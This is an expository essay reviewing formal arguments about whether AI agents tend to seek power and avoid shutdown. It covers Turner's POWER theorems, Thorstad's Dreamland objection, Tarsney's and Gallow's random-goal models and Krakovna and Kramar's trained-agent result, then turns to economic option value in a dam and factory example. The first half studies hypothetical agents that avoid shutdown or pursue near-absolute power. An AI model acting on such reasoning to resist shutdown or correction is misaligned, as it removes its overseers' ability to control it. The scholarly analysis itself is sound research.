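Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but allow any reward function over its states in place of the score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. In their example, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run distributions by going elsewhere. Not going left is therefore better under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the real score.

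This supports only avoiding an immediate death. A player who dies later leaves a different final position on the screen, and so enters a different terminal state. These later deaths are also resting states that the player can reach by surviving now. Some reward functions favour staying alive a little longer only because they favour one of these later deaths.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. Turner and colleagues give an example in which such an action is not optimal for most reward functions. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with POWER 2/3, but going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

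The same numbers arise in a small railway example. Suppose Maria wants to settle in one of three towns, A, B or C. She can take a train to A, or to a junction where she cannot stay but can change for B or C. Trains also run from A to the junction, but not back. If she goes to A first, she can still choose any of the three towns, and the best of three is worth 3/4 on average. If she goes straight to the junction, she can choose only B or C, and the best of two is worth 2/3 on average.

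But she should go to A first only if A is her favourite, which has probability 1/3. Once she knows she doesn't want A, keeping it open is useless to her. If she prefers B, for example, going through A takes a step she could have spent in B.

If Maria is very patient, the lost step barely affects POWER. When A is her favourite, it is worth 1/4 more to her on average than the better of the other two. This happens a third of the time, so the average gain is 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. In the other two thirds of cases, going through A lowers her utility only slightly. The mean takes the sizes of gains and losses into account, so the occasional large gain outweighs the frequent tiny losses. Those losses decide the result if we only count how often each route is optimal. Turner and colleagues describe this as a contrast between the mean and the median.

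The earlier theorem does not apply because every trip to B or C through A arrives a step late, so it is not a copy of the direct trip. The conflict also depends on both routes leading to the same towns. If an irreversible choice leads to two separate sets of long-run distributions, and one contains a copy of the other, the larger set tends to offer more POWER and to contain the best choice. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions cannot be undone.

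The example also shows that having options is different from choosing to keep them. Maria has reason to value the route through A before she knows what she wants, but once she knows, an open option is worth something only if she might use it.

### Dreamland

All these results favour the side with more states to choose from. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) uses this to reverse the argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

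If the agent can also stay put in each Dreamland state, three states are enough to copy either room. One replaces the entrance, and the other two replace R1 and R2. The theorem about copies then applies without the difficulty that shutdown caused, so going to Dreamland tends to be optimal compared with entering either room, for every discount factor.

A larger Dreamland strengthens the tendency. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. If the highest reward among these 100 states and L1, L2, R1 and R2 is in Dreamland, the agent should go there. Going there is therefore best for at least 100 of every 104 relabellings. With independent uniform rewards, Dreamland is best for about 97% of reward functions, compared with 24% for the single shutdown state it replaced.

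In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad again presents the example as a dilemma for anyone who thinks the theorems reveal a serious danger. Defenders can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remedy by building a Dreamland and teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the Dreamland states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this answer, but he thinks defenders who give it must abandon the counting argument. If a hundred harmless states are no more attractive than one, we cannot conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

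The result is mathematically correct. When critics redescribed the end of Pac-Man as many states, Turner replied that the redescription was false. That reply doesn't work here, because Thorstad changes the environment itself and gives the agent a real choice between the new states.

However, Dreamland would work as a remedy only for agents whose rewards vary about as much between sheep counts as across the rest of the world. An agent that wants to cure cancer has no use for any sheep count, so adding a million more would not draw it to Dreamland. Under the theorem, most relabelled goals favour Dreamland because most relabellings move rewards from states outside it to the sheep-count states. Anyone who finds this an absurd way to predict what a real agent would do has reason to distrust the same counting argument when it favours avoiding shutdown.

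The other reply seems right about most goals people discuss, and the two-room environment shows how much difference it makes. Suppose the available moves stay the same, but all 100 Dreamland states have a single common reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The share of reward functions for which Dreamland is best then falls from 97% to 24%, the same as for shutdown.

But if we treat similar states alike inside Dreamland, we have to do the same outside. If R1 and R2 also always had equal rewards, the right room's POWER would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and it would lose its advantage over shutdown. A defender of the theorems can answer that many goals depend on differences between states of the outside world, while few depend on sheep counts. This is plausible and would restore a general reason to avoid shutdown, but it is a claim about goals that can't be derived from a diagram of states and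 arrows.

Dreamland therefore challenges the inference from the number of states to the appeal of a choice. It does not refute the theorems or show that agents would be content to be shut down. In a Markov decision process, two states are different whenever the model lists them separately, and a relabelling may then give them any two rewards from the list. Two screens that differ by one sheep count as much as two screens that differ in everything the agent cares about. Even Turner's Pac-Man example depends on this. If a player doesn't care which final position the screen shows, dying now and dying later are the same ending, and the number of possible later deaths gives no reason to wait.

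Later theorems in the same tradition use the same arithmetic. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, build on results in which several permutations of a reward function each redirect the agent from one set of actions to another. They consider an agent that has learned a reward function in training and then meets an unfamiliar state, from which it can shut down or go elsewhere. Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that each additional recurrent state, to which the agent can be sure of returning, provides another permutation that makes shutdown suboptimal for a sufficiently patient agent. Adding such states can make the probability of shutdown as low as we like, just as adding states to Dreamland can raise the probability of going there.

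Thorstad's main objection to this model is that it treats every reward function compatible with the agent's training as equally likely. Predicting behaviour from a count of relabellings requires some such assumption about probabilities. Tarsney makes this assumption explicit by drawing utility functions from a distribution that relabelling leaves unchanged.

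## Decision trees with randomly drawn goals: what the counts predict

Tarsney wanted results that didn't depend on rewards collected at every step, so he replaced the Markov decision process with a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes, which the agent may rank in any way. Maria's Saturday is a small example: the weather is random, the train is her choice, and the four histories are the outcomes.

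The agent may randomise between policies, so its reachable set includes every mixture of the lotteries in it. With three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent getting one outcome for certain. A reachable set is then a region of the triangle without dents or holes.

### What a random goal is

Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, but the observer has no idea what it wants. Tarsney represents this ignorance by a probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions. Relabelling the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, so it favours no outcome in advance. Every region of the space of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. Functions that give every outcome the same utility have probability zero, so the agent almost surely cares which outcome it gets. Tarsney does not assume that the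 utilities are independent or uniformly distributed. A *random agent* has a utility function drawn from such a distribution, and chooses at random when its options tie.

Suppose a random agent chooses between two branches, one ranked above the other. The ranking is *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one, *strictly convergent* if it is always more likely to choose the higher branch, and *absolutely convergent* if it always does so with probability 1. "Always" means under every distribution that meets the three conditions, so even weak convergence is demanding.

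### Inclusion and interiority

The simplest ranking places one branch above another if its reachable set strictly contains the other's. Weak convergence then follows from the basic inequality. Strict convergence also requires that some random agents gain from the extra lotteries.

Suppose the larger set contains a lottery that the smaller set lacks. Because the smaller set has no dents, we can draw a straight line across the triangle with the extra lottery on one side and the whole smaller set on the other. Lotteries with equal expected utility also lie on straight lines, so we can choose a utility function whose expected utility rises as we cross the dividing line towards the extra lottery. An agent with that function strictly prefers the larger set, and so do agents with slightly different functions. This group of functions has positive probability, and no agent strictly prefers the smaller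 set, so an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely to strictly prefer the larger set than the smaller one.

The option with extra lotteries is not certain to be chosen, because many agents have no use for them. If the utilities of Maria's four histories are independent and uniform, the day pass is strictly better than the ticket unless she prefers the beach in both kinds of weather, which has probability 1/4. In that case the two are equally good, and if she breaks the tie by tossing a coin, her overall probability of taking the pass is 7/8.

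Tarsney gets absolute convergence from a stricter ranking, which he calls interiority. It requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie inside the larger set, so that a small enough shift of probability between any outcomes gives a lottery that is still in the larger set. If we take the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, the agent prefers the result, which the larger set also contains. This holds for any agent that prefers some outcome to another.

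Room in every direction is a demanding condition, however. No rail pass meets it, because none lets Maria make dry weather more likely. A traveller who cares only about the weather is indifferent between the pass and the ticket. Tarsney suggests that survival typically beats death in this stricter sense, but that also seems too strong. If the outcomes record anything the agent cannot influence, such as the weather on another planet, its reachable set is flat and has no interior. Tarsney does acknowledge that treating money or energy this way involves considerable idealisation, since such resources would have to help with every possible end.

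### Relabelled sets

Neither ranking applies unless one set contains the other, so Tarsney also compares sets after relabelling. Under this comparison, one branch ranks at least as high as another if its reachable set contains a relabelled copy of the other's. Weak convergence combines the basic inequality with the swapping argument, which relies on a utility function and its swapped version being equally likely.

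The swapping argument works only if applying the relabelling twice restores the original order. Turner and colleagues require this, but Tarsney's definition allows any relabelling, so his result fails in some cases. Suppose one branch leads to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) over three outcomes and the other to (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Moving every probability one place to the right, and the last to the front, turns the first lottery into the second. Under Tarsney's definition, each branch therefore ranks at least as high as the other, and his result implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. But if the agent finds two outcomes perfect and the third worthless, and each outcome is equally likely to be the worthless one, the agent prefers the first branch two-thirds of the time.

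| Utilities of the three outcomes | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

The first branch is better in two of the three cases. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions and still put nearly all its probability close to these three functions, so weak convergence fails. It holds again if only swaps are allowed, and this restriction loses little because Tarsney's worked examples use swaps anyway.

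Even when the relabelling only swaps two outcomes, a branch that offers strictly more after relabelling need not be more popular among randomly drawn goals. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and one more.

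All three lotteries give the third outcome the same probability, so only the first two outcomes matter. An agent that prefers the first outcome goes up, where that outcome is most likely. An agent that prefers the second goes down and takes the last lottery. These preferences are equally common, so agents with randomly drawn goals split evenly between up and down. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

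Averaged over all agents, the lower branch is still worth 1/36 more than the upper one, although no more agents choose it. With independent uniform utilities, the first two outcomes differ by 1/3 on average. Agents that prefer the second gain 1/3 of that difference by going down, while agents that prefer the first would lose 1/6 of it. POWER and the count of optimal routes differed in the same way in the example of the three towns.

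Tarsney recovers strict convergence with a fourth ranking, which requires the larger set to extend beyond the copy in every direction. Agents that only slightly prefer the smaller set to its copy then choose the larger set, because the outcomes around the copy let them improve on it by more than that slight difference. Their choices break the even split in favor of the larger set. The ranking is still not absolutely convergent, since an agent with a strong enough preference for the original outcomes still chooses the smaller set.

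### No complete ranking

These rankings leave many pairs of branches uncompared. Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking of all decision trees can avoid this. His example works with three or more outcomes. With three, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

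| Agent's utilities | Ruling one out | Raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The first agent wants to lower the chance of the one bad outcome, while the second wants to raise the chance of the one good outcome. Relabelling preserves both types, and Tarsney's conditions allow distributions that consist almost entirely of either. So however a complete ranking orders the two branches, even if it ranks them equally, some permitted distribution makes random agents almost certain to choose against it.

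A numerical measure of power does not reliably predict which branch an agent will choose. Tarsney considers averaging the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes. In the example, this average is about 0.69 for the branch where the agent can rule out one outcome and 0.65 for the branch where it can raise one outcome's probability, but hard-to-please agents still choose the second.

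More assumptions about the distribution allow more predictions. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, the agent prefers to rule one out whenever the utility of its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best, which happens two thirds of the time. But this figure depends on the uniform distribution, and not knowing the utilities is not enough to justify assuming that distribution.

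### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the rankings matter less when an agent could get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can reach the whole triangle, so every agent likes having it at least as much as any alternative. Real agents never have such power, but a small change in the reachable set changes expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

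How much risk an agent would take to gain absolute power depends on the utility it expects otherwise. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a bid for absolute power that leads to the worst outcome with probability p, and otherwise to the best, has expected utility 1 − p. An agent that expects 0.4 without the bid would accept any risk below 60%, while one that expects 0.95 would accept only a risk below 5%.

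Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about future AI agents if their abilities give them a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It predicts much less if they live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have nothing close to it, and pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

Gaining power in Tarsney's sense also need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others.

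### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he makes more specific assumptions and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assumes that the utility of every possible world has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the utilities of other worlds. The symmetry excludes populations made up mostly of easy-to-please or hard-to-please agents. His worlds also include the act the agent chose, much as action-observation histories did in the pixel world.

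Under these assumptions, given any two acts in a one-off decision, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either one. A bias can still appear when there are three or more acts, because a 50% chance of being preferred to each alternative separately does not determine an act's chance of being preferred to all of them.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose utilities are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act then has standard deviation σ times the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is σ for an act with one certain result and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely results, because averaging four independent utilities cancels out some of the highs and lows. If the agent chooses between one certain act and two acts with four equally likely results, the certain act is best about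 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The certain act is also the worst about 40% of the time, but the agent can then choose one of the others.

The bias only makes some acts more likely than others. Gallow shows that each of n available acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, so with three acts, each has at least a 25% chance.

Agents with randomly drawn desires also tend to preserve them. In Gallow's example, an agent can keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the utilities of these three worlds, measured by its present desires, come from the same distribution, keeping those desires is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues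 that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias most relevant to optionality is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines an agent that is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten equally promising prizes, only one agent in ten prefers the first to all the others, so nine in ten wait. The result is the same whether the agent commits to a plan on the first day or predicts each day what it will want to do later.

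The preference for more choices holds only if other things are equal, and the bias towards certainty can work against it. If we replace the two chancy acts in the earlier calculation with a single branch that leads to a choice between them, the agent takes that branch about 60% of the time, compared with 67% if both later options had certain results. The bias towards certainty can even reverse the preference for more choices. If one branch offers two certain results and the other offers three lotteries, each over a hundred equally likely worlds, the agent takes the branch with fewer choices about 71% of the time.

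A bias towards more choices also doesn't imply a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with randomly drawn goals is likely to play. The possibility of further choices favours playing, even though playing makes the agent less likely to be alive to face them.

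Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's fears about superintelligence. But such means could still be more likely than others even if a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Nine in ten random agents wait for the second prize, although any two prizes are equally likely to be preferred. Similarly, most of the best plans in a given environment could begin with improving technology. In an online discussion, Gallow granted that being more numerous favours such plans, but said that being less predictable counts against them and that he had no idea which effect would be larger in the decision at issue.

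Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival mostly because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney treats being alive and idle as roughly equivalent to being dead, whereas in Gallow's model they are different worlds, and an agent with randomly drawn goals may prefer either. Tarsney discusses a related case in which an agent dislikes seeking power in itself. He thinks this possibility rules out absolute convergence but perhaps not the weaker kinds, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

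### From possible goals to an actual agent

An actual agent has one utility function, and Thorstad objects that facts about its relabellings are "motivationally inert". An agent in the two-room environment that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to everything else will shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and R2 gives a function that favours the right room, but the agent does not have that function and has no reason to act on it.

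This holds even if the agent is uncertain about its rewards. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that such an agent already accounts for the alternatives when it calculates expected utility. The count must therefore concern how easily the agent could have had different goals, and he does not think a relabelling shows how easily it could have.

His example is a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but this does not show that he could easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is the best option under only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four acts, down from one of two, but the additional crimes do not make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

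One reply is that the count is meant to guide an observer's expectations before they learn anything about the agent's goals, rather than to describe the agent's motives. It therefore no longer applies once the observer knows how those goals came about, and we know a great deal about how people come to help old ladies. Tarsney's claims fit this reading. He says he has given no argument for treating the goals of future AI agents as random, and allows that they may predictably turn out to be averse to seeking power. But he also thinks a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so for him the exact probabilities in a sense don't matter.

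Thorstad replies that designers do not choose goals blindly. A theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment. Anyone who thinks they will fail to do so has to argue for that separately. He quotes one such attempt from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022). They conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced system, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, training could produce the relabelled goals. Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond what they have proved.

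The objection does limit what we can infer from the number of relabellings. That number is evidence about an agent only if we also have reason to think that the process that produced its goals was equally likely to produce the relabelled ones.

### Simple goals and trained goals

When critics object to Gallow's way of drawing desires at random, he asks them which distribution they would use instead. A common suggestion is to give simpler goals more weight. For example, a goal whose shortest description takes b bits could have a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.

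This removes the guarantee that swapping provided. In the pixel world, a goal that makes dying best has 10¹⁹⁶ swapped versions. We can describe each one by giving the original goal and the number of the swap, but writing that number takes about 651 bits. Each version may therefore weigh only about 10⁻¹⁹⁶ times as much as the original, which would cancel the advantage in numbers. The description must also specify enough of the environment to define the swaps, which lowers the guaranteed weight further. In the discussion of Turner's example, one defender of the argument claimed that it would survive such a weighting, then withdrew the claim for this reason.

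The calculation does not show that simple goals favour dying. Some of the swapped goals may have much shorter descriptions, and many simple goals favour survival, such as maximising the number of black pixels on the final screen. But if the screen freezes after the fatal move, the simple goal of changing as few pixels as possible favours dying at once, because a living agent has to flip a pixel at every step. If we weighted goals by simplicity, we would have to examine the simple goals themselves instead of counting relabellings.

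Krakovna and Kramar, in the earlier paper on trained agents, restrict the count differently, to goals that agree with the rewards the agent received in training. They call these goals the training-compatible goal set. A relabelling may then shuffle rewards only among states whose rewards training did not determine, but they prove that the agent will still probably avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose training doesn't constrain the rewards of shutdown or of three other states where a very patient agent could stay. Shutdown is then strictly best under at most a quarter of the allowed relabellings, even if training constrains the rewards of other states. But the argument requires shutdown's reward to be unconstrained. If training has fixed that reward at 0.9, and the other three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

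This partly answers Thorstad's complaint, because the training rewards do not rule out the relabelled goals. But compatibility with the training rewards does not make these goals equally likely, since a system may carry over what it learned about familiar states to similar new ones. Thorstad's objection to counting all compatible goals alike therefore still applies. Krakovna and Kramar say their result holds under simplifying assumptions, and the even weighting is one of the most important.

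In 2023, Turner raised a more basic objection to his pixel-world post, calling it irrelevant in practice because it confuses utility with reward. In his view, a reward function usually supplies the signals that adjust a network during training, and the trained network need not have reward as a goal or represent the function at all. If so, counting reward functions is not a way to count goals. He expected the post to harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed this distinction.

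Part of this criticism does not apply to Tarsney, whose utility functions represent what the agent wants, regardless of how it was trained. Turner's other criticism, that real systems do not follow optimal policies, also applies to Tarsney and Gallow, since both assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli had already relaxed that assumption in 2022 by asking only whether changing a parameter redirects an agent's choices. Their results cover more kinds of decision-maker, but to predict what a particular one will do, we still need to know how likely each parameter setting is.

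## A factory that can be built now or later: option value under uncertainty

The counting arguments assume an observer who does not know what the agent wants. Economists more often study an agent that has a known aim, such as profit, but is uncertain about the world. Whether such an agent should keep an option open depends largely on what it expects to learn, and the usual example is a dam.

Suppose a government can build a hydroelectric dam that would permanently flood a valley. If it builds in the first of two periods, it has the dam in both. If it waits, it can choose between the dam and the valley in the second period, after learning what the valley is worth. The dam is worth 100 in the second period. The valley will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability, perhaps depending on which species biologists find there.

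A planner who compares averages chooses the dam, worth 100, over the valley, worth 90. But a government that waits will keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 160 and build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 20, so its second period is worth (160 + 100)/2 = 130 on average. The extra 30 is the *quasi-option value*, the expected gain from keeping a choice open while information arrives.

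This can change what the government should do today. If having the dam in the first period is worth 20 more than having the valley, building now brings 120 in total. That is better than the 100 from planning to build later whatever the news, but worse than the 130 from waiting for the news and then deciding. The government should build now only if the first-period gain is more than 30.

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which is about the development of wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered whether to build a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result and not its spread.

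Write A and B for what the two options will be worth in the second period, and E for the average over everything the government might learn. The formula, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives from the two-period model, is then

quasi-option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

In the first term the government chooses after learning the news, and in the second it chooses before. The difference is never negative, because the government can always ignore the news.

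Waiting for news is worth something only if some possible news would change the choice. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it still has only the averages to go by, so both terms are 100 and the option value is zero. If it learns whether the valley will be worth 95 or 85, it builds the dam in either case, so both terms are again 100.

The "quasi" distinguishes this quantity from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which depends on people's dislike of risk and, as Fisher notes, can be negative.

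The dam example also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the government builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". If the government can discover a project's cost only by starting work on it, it learns nothing by waiting and may do better to start.

It also matters that the dam is all or nothing. When a government can choose how much of a valley to develop, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour developing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that this prospect favours less development in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are sufficiently unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

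### Building now or next year

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) brought similar reasoning to a much wider audience. One of its examples is a firm that can build a widget factory. Siddiqui works through the numbers in the *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* lecture notes.

The factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so money a year away is worth 1/1.1 as much as money now (a discount factor of about 0.91). At this rate, a fixed amount received every year forever, starting next year, is worth ten times that amount today.

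If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600, earns 200 this year and can expect an average of 200 in each later year. Its expected profit in today's money, or *net present value*, is

−1,600 + 200 + 10 × 200 = 600.

The traditional rule is to go ahead with any project whose net present value is positive, so the firm should build.

Now suppose it waits a year. If the price rises to 300, a new factory is worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, and the firm builds it for a profit of 1,700. If the price falls to 100, a factory is worth only 1,100, and the firm keeps its money. Waiting is therefore worth

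½ × 1,700/1.1 ≈ 773,

which is 173 more than building now. The project is profitable on average, and the firm should still leave it for a year.

This holds even if the firm does not dislike risk. Siddiqui points out that the firm could cancel the price risk by agreeing today to sell eleven widgets next year at 200 each. It would lose 1,100 on this contract if the price rose and gain 1,100 if the price fell, which offsets the difference in the factory's value. The contract leaves the expected profit from building now at 600, so waiting is still better.

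The result requires that the firm can't get its money back. If it could sell the factory next year for the full 1,600, it would keep the factory if the product's price turned out high and sell it if the price turned out low. Building now would then be worth about 827, more than waiting. The firm should build at once if it can recover at least 1,480 of the 1,600. In practice it may recover far less. Siddiqui explains that the conditions that make one firm want to leave an industry also make its equipment unattractive to the other firms. Even for general-purpose equipment, buyers who can't tell a good machine from a bad one will pay only an average price.

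### What waiting costs

The 173 is a gain minus a smaller loss. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) separates the two by considering a firm that must decide today whether to build next year, without seeing the price first. The firm would earn the same expected 600, but a year later, so the plan is worth 600/1.1 ≈ 545 today.

Delay alone therefore costs about 55, because the firm gives up 200 in first-year revenue but saves about 145 by paying the 1,600 a year later. Seeing the price before deciding adds about 227 (half of 500/1.1), because half the time the firm avoids building a factory that would lose 500.

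Either 227 or 173 could be called "the option value". The 227 is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning given that the firm waits. The 173 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which is how much better the firm can do if it may wait and learn than if it must build now or never.

Fisher claimed that the two option values were the same. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the parts they seem to share, which is correct only if waiting is best both with and without learning. In the factory example, waiting is best with learning (773 against 600), but building now is best without it (600 against 545). Mensink and Requate corrected Fisher's claim in their 2005 paper, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of information and the value of postponement, which can be negative.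 In the factory example, the value of information is 227 and the value of postponement is −55, for a total of about 173.

Mixing up the two measures can lead to a wrong decision. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the firm should build now only if the net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to build later without learning anything. Here the net present value is 600 and that sum is 227 + 545 ≈ 773, so the firm should wait. Comparing 600 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly favor building, because it ignores that a firm that waits can still build later. The rule is simpler with Dixit and Pindyck's measure, because a positive value always means that the firm should wait. Traeger recommends that measure for making decisions, and the quasi-option value for understanding what is at stake in them.

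The terms are still not settled. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the total gain from waiting rather than making the best immediate commitment, which is closer to Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

### Only the bad news counts

A higher possible price would not give the firm more reason to wait. If the high price were 500 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,600 and waiting 1,773, so the difference would still be 173. If the price rises, the firm ends up with a factory and earns the high price from next year onwards, whether it built now or waited.

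A lower low price does increase the advantage of waiting. If the price could fall to 50 instead of 100, building now would be worth only 350, while waiting would still be worth 773 because the firm would not build at either low price. The advantage of waiting would grow from 173 to 423. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and credits it to the economist Ben Bernanke. The firm waits to avoid building a factory that would lose money, so the advantage of waiting depends on how likely that loss is and how large it would be.

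The principle leads to a much stricter test for building. Suppose this year's price is P and will rise or fall by half next year. Building now makes a profit on average if P is above 145, but it is better than waiting only if P is above 249. Between those prices, the firm should wait even though building now is profitable on average. If the price could instead rise or fall by three quarters, P would have to be above 388 to justify building now. If it could rise or fall by half next year and then by half of its new level the year after, the threshold would be about 300 by Siddiqui's calculation, because the price could fall a second time and waiting would let the firm find out.

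These thresholds all follow from the rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) that a firm should invest only when waiting would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Bernanke used this rule to explain booms and slumps. If many firms become unsure about the long run at the same time, they can all have good reason to put off investing until they know more.

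Waiting can also be worth more than building now when the uncertainty is about the cost of the factory. In another of Siddiqui's examples, the price stays at 200, but the factory will cost either 2,400 or 800 next year. Building now is still worth 600, and waiting is worth 636. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) adds interest rates to the risks that matter, and stresses the importance of stability and credibility for governments that want to stimulate investment.

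### Impatience can make waiting more attractive

In the factory example, a higher interest rate favours waiting, at least at first, even though it makes the future count for less. The table changes only the interest rate and keeps the original costs and prices. The last column gives Dixit and Pindyck's value, which is the gain from being allowed to wait compared with having to build now or never.

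| Interest rate | Build now | Wait and then decide | Quasi-option value | Gain from being allowed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 2,476 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 600 | 773 | 227 | 173 |
| 15% | −67 | 304 | 304 | 304 |
| 20% | −400 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 25% | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an interest rate of 5%, a factory is worth 2,100 even if the price falls to 100, so a firm that waits will build next year at either price, and waiting only costs it 124. At 10%, building would be a mistake if the price fell, so it is worth waiting to find out. At 15%, building now loses money on average, and only a firm that waits can expect a profit. The firm should switch from building now to waiting at a rate of about 7.6%.

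The firm pays 1,600 at once and gets it back over many years, so a higher interest rate reduces the present value of the revenue much more than that of the cost. A higher rate also increases the benefit of delaying the payment. At 5%, paying a year later saves the firm 76 in present value, well below the 200 it loses in revenue. At 15% it saves 209, so delay would be worthwhile even if the firm learned nothing by waiting.

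The value of waiting falls with each row, from 2,476 to zero, but at first the value of building now falls faster, so the gain from being allowed to wait grows. That gain peaks at about 350, when the interest rate is about 14.3% and building now just breaks even. Above about 23%, the firm should not build even at the high price, so the right to wait is worthless.

In an example from Traeger, impatience works the other way and favors acting now. A project costs 1 and brings benefits worth either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Carrying it out now is worth 1 on average. Waiting, and going ahead only if the benefits are 4, is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, multiplied by the discount factor for the delay. A policy maker should therefore wait if the discount factor is above 2/3 and act now if it is below. Impatience doesn't change what the benefits are worth relative to the cost here, so it only reduces the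 value of waiting. In the factory example it also makes the project itself worth less, and at rates between 5% and 14.3% this second effect is larger.

### Waiting can close options too

So far, waiting has kept the firm's options open and cost it only a year's revenue. But suppose a rival might take the only suitable site during that year. If this happens with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 773, and the firm should build now if p is more than about 22%. Siddiqui makes the general point that competitors who may enter the market can lower the value of waiting.

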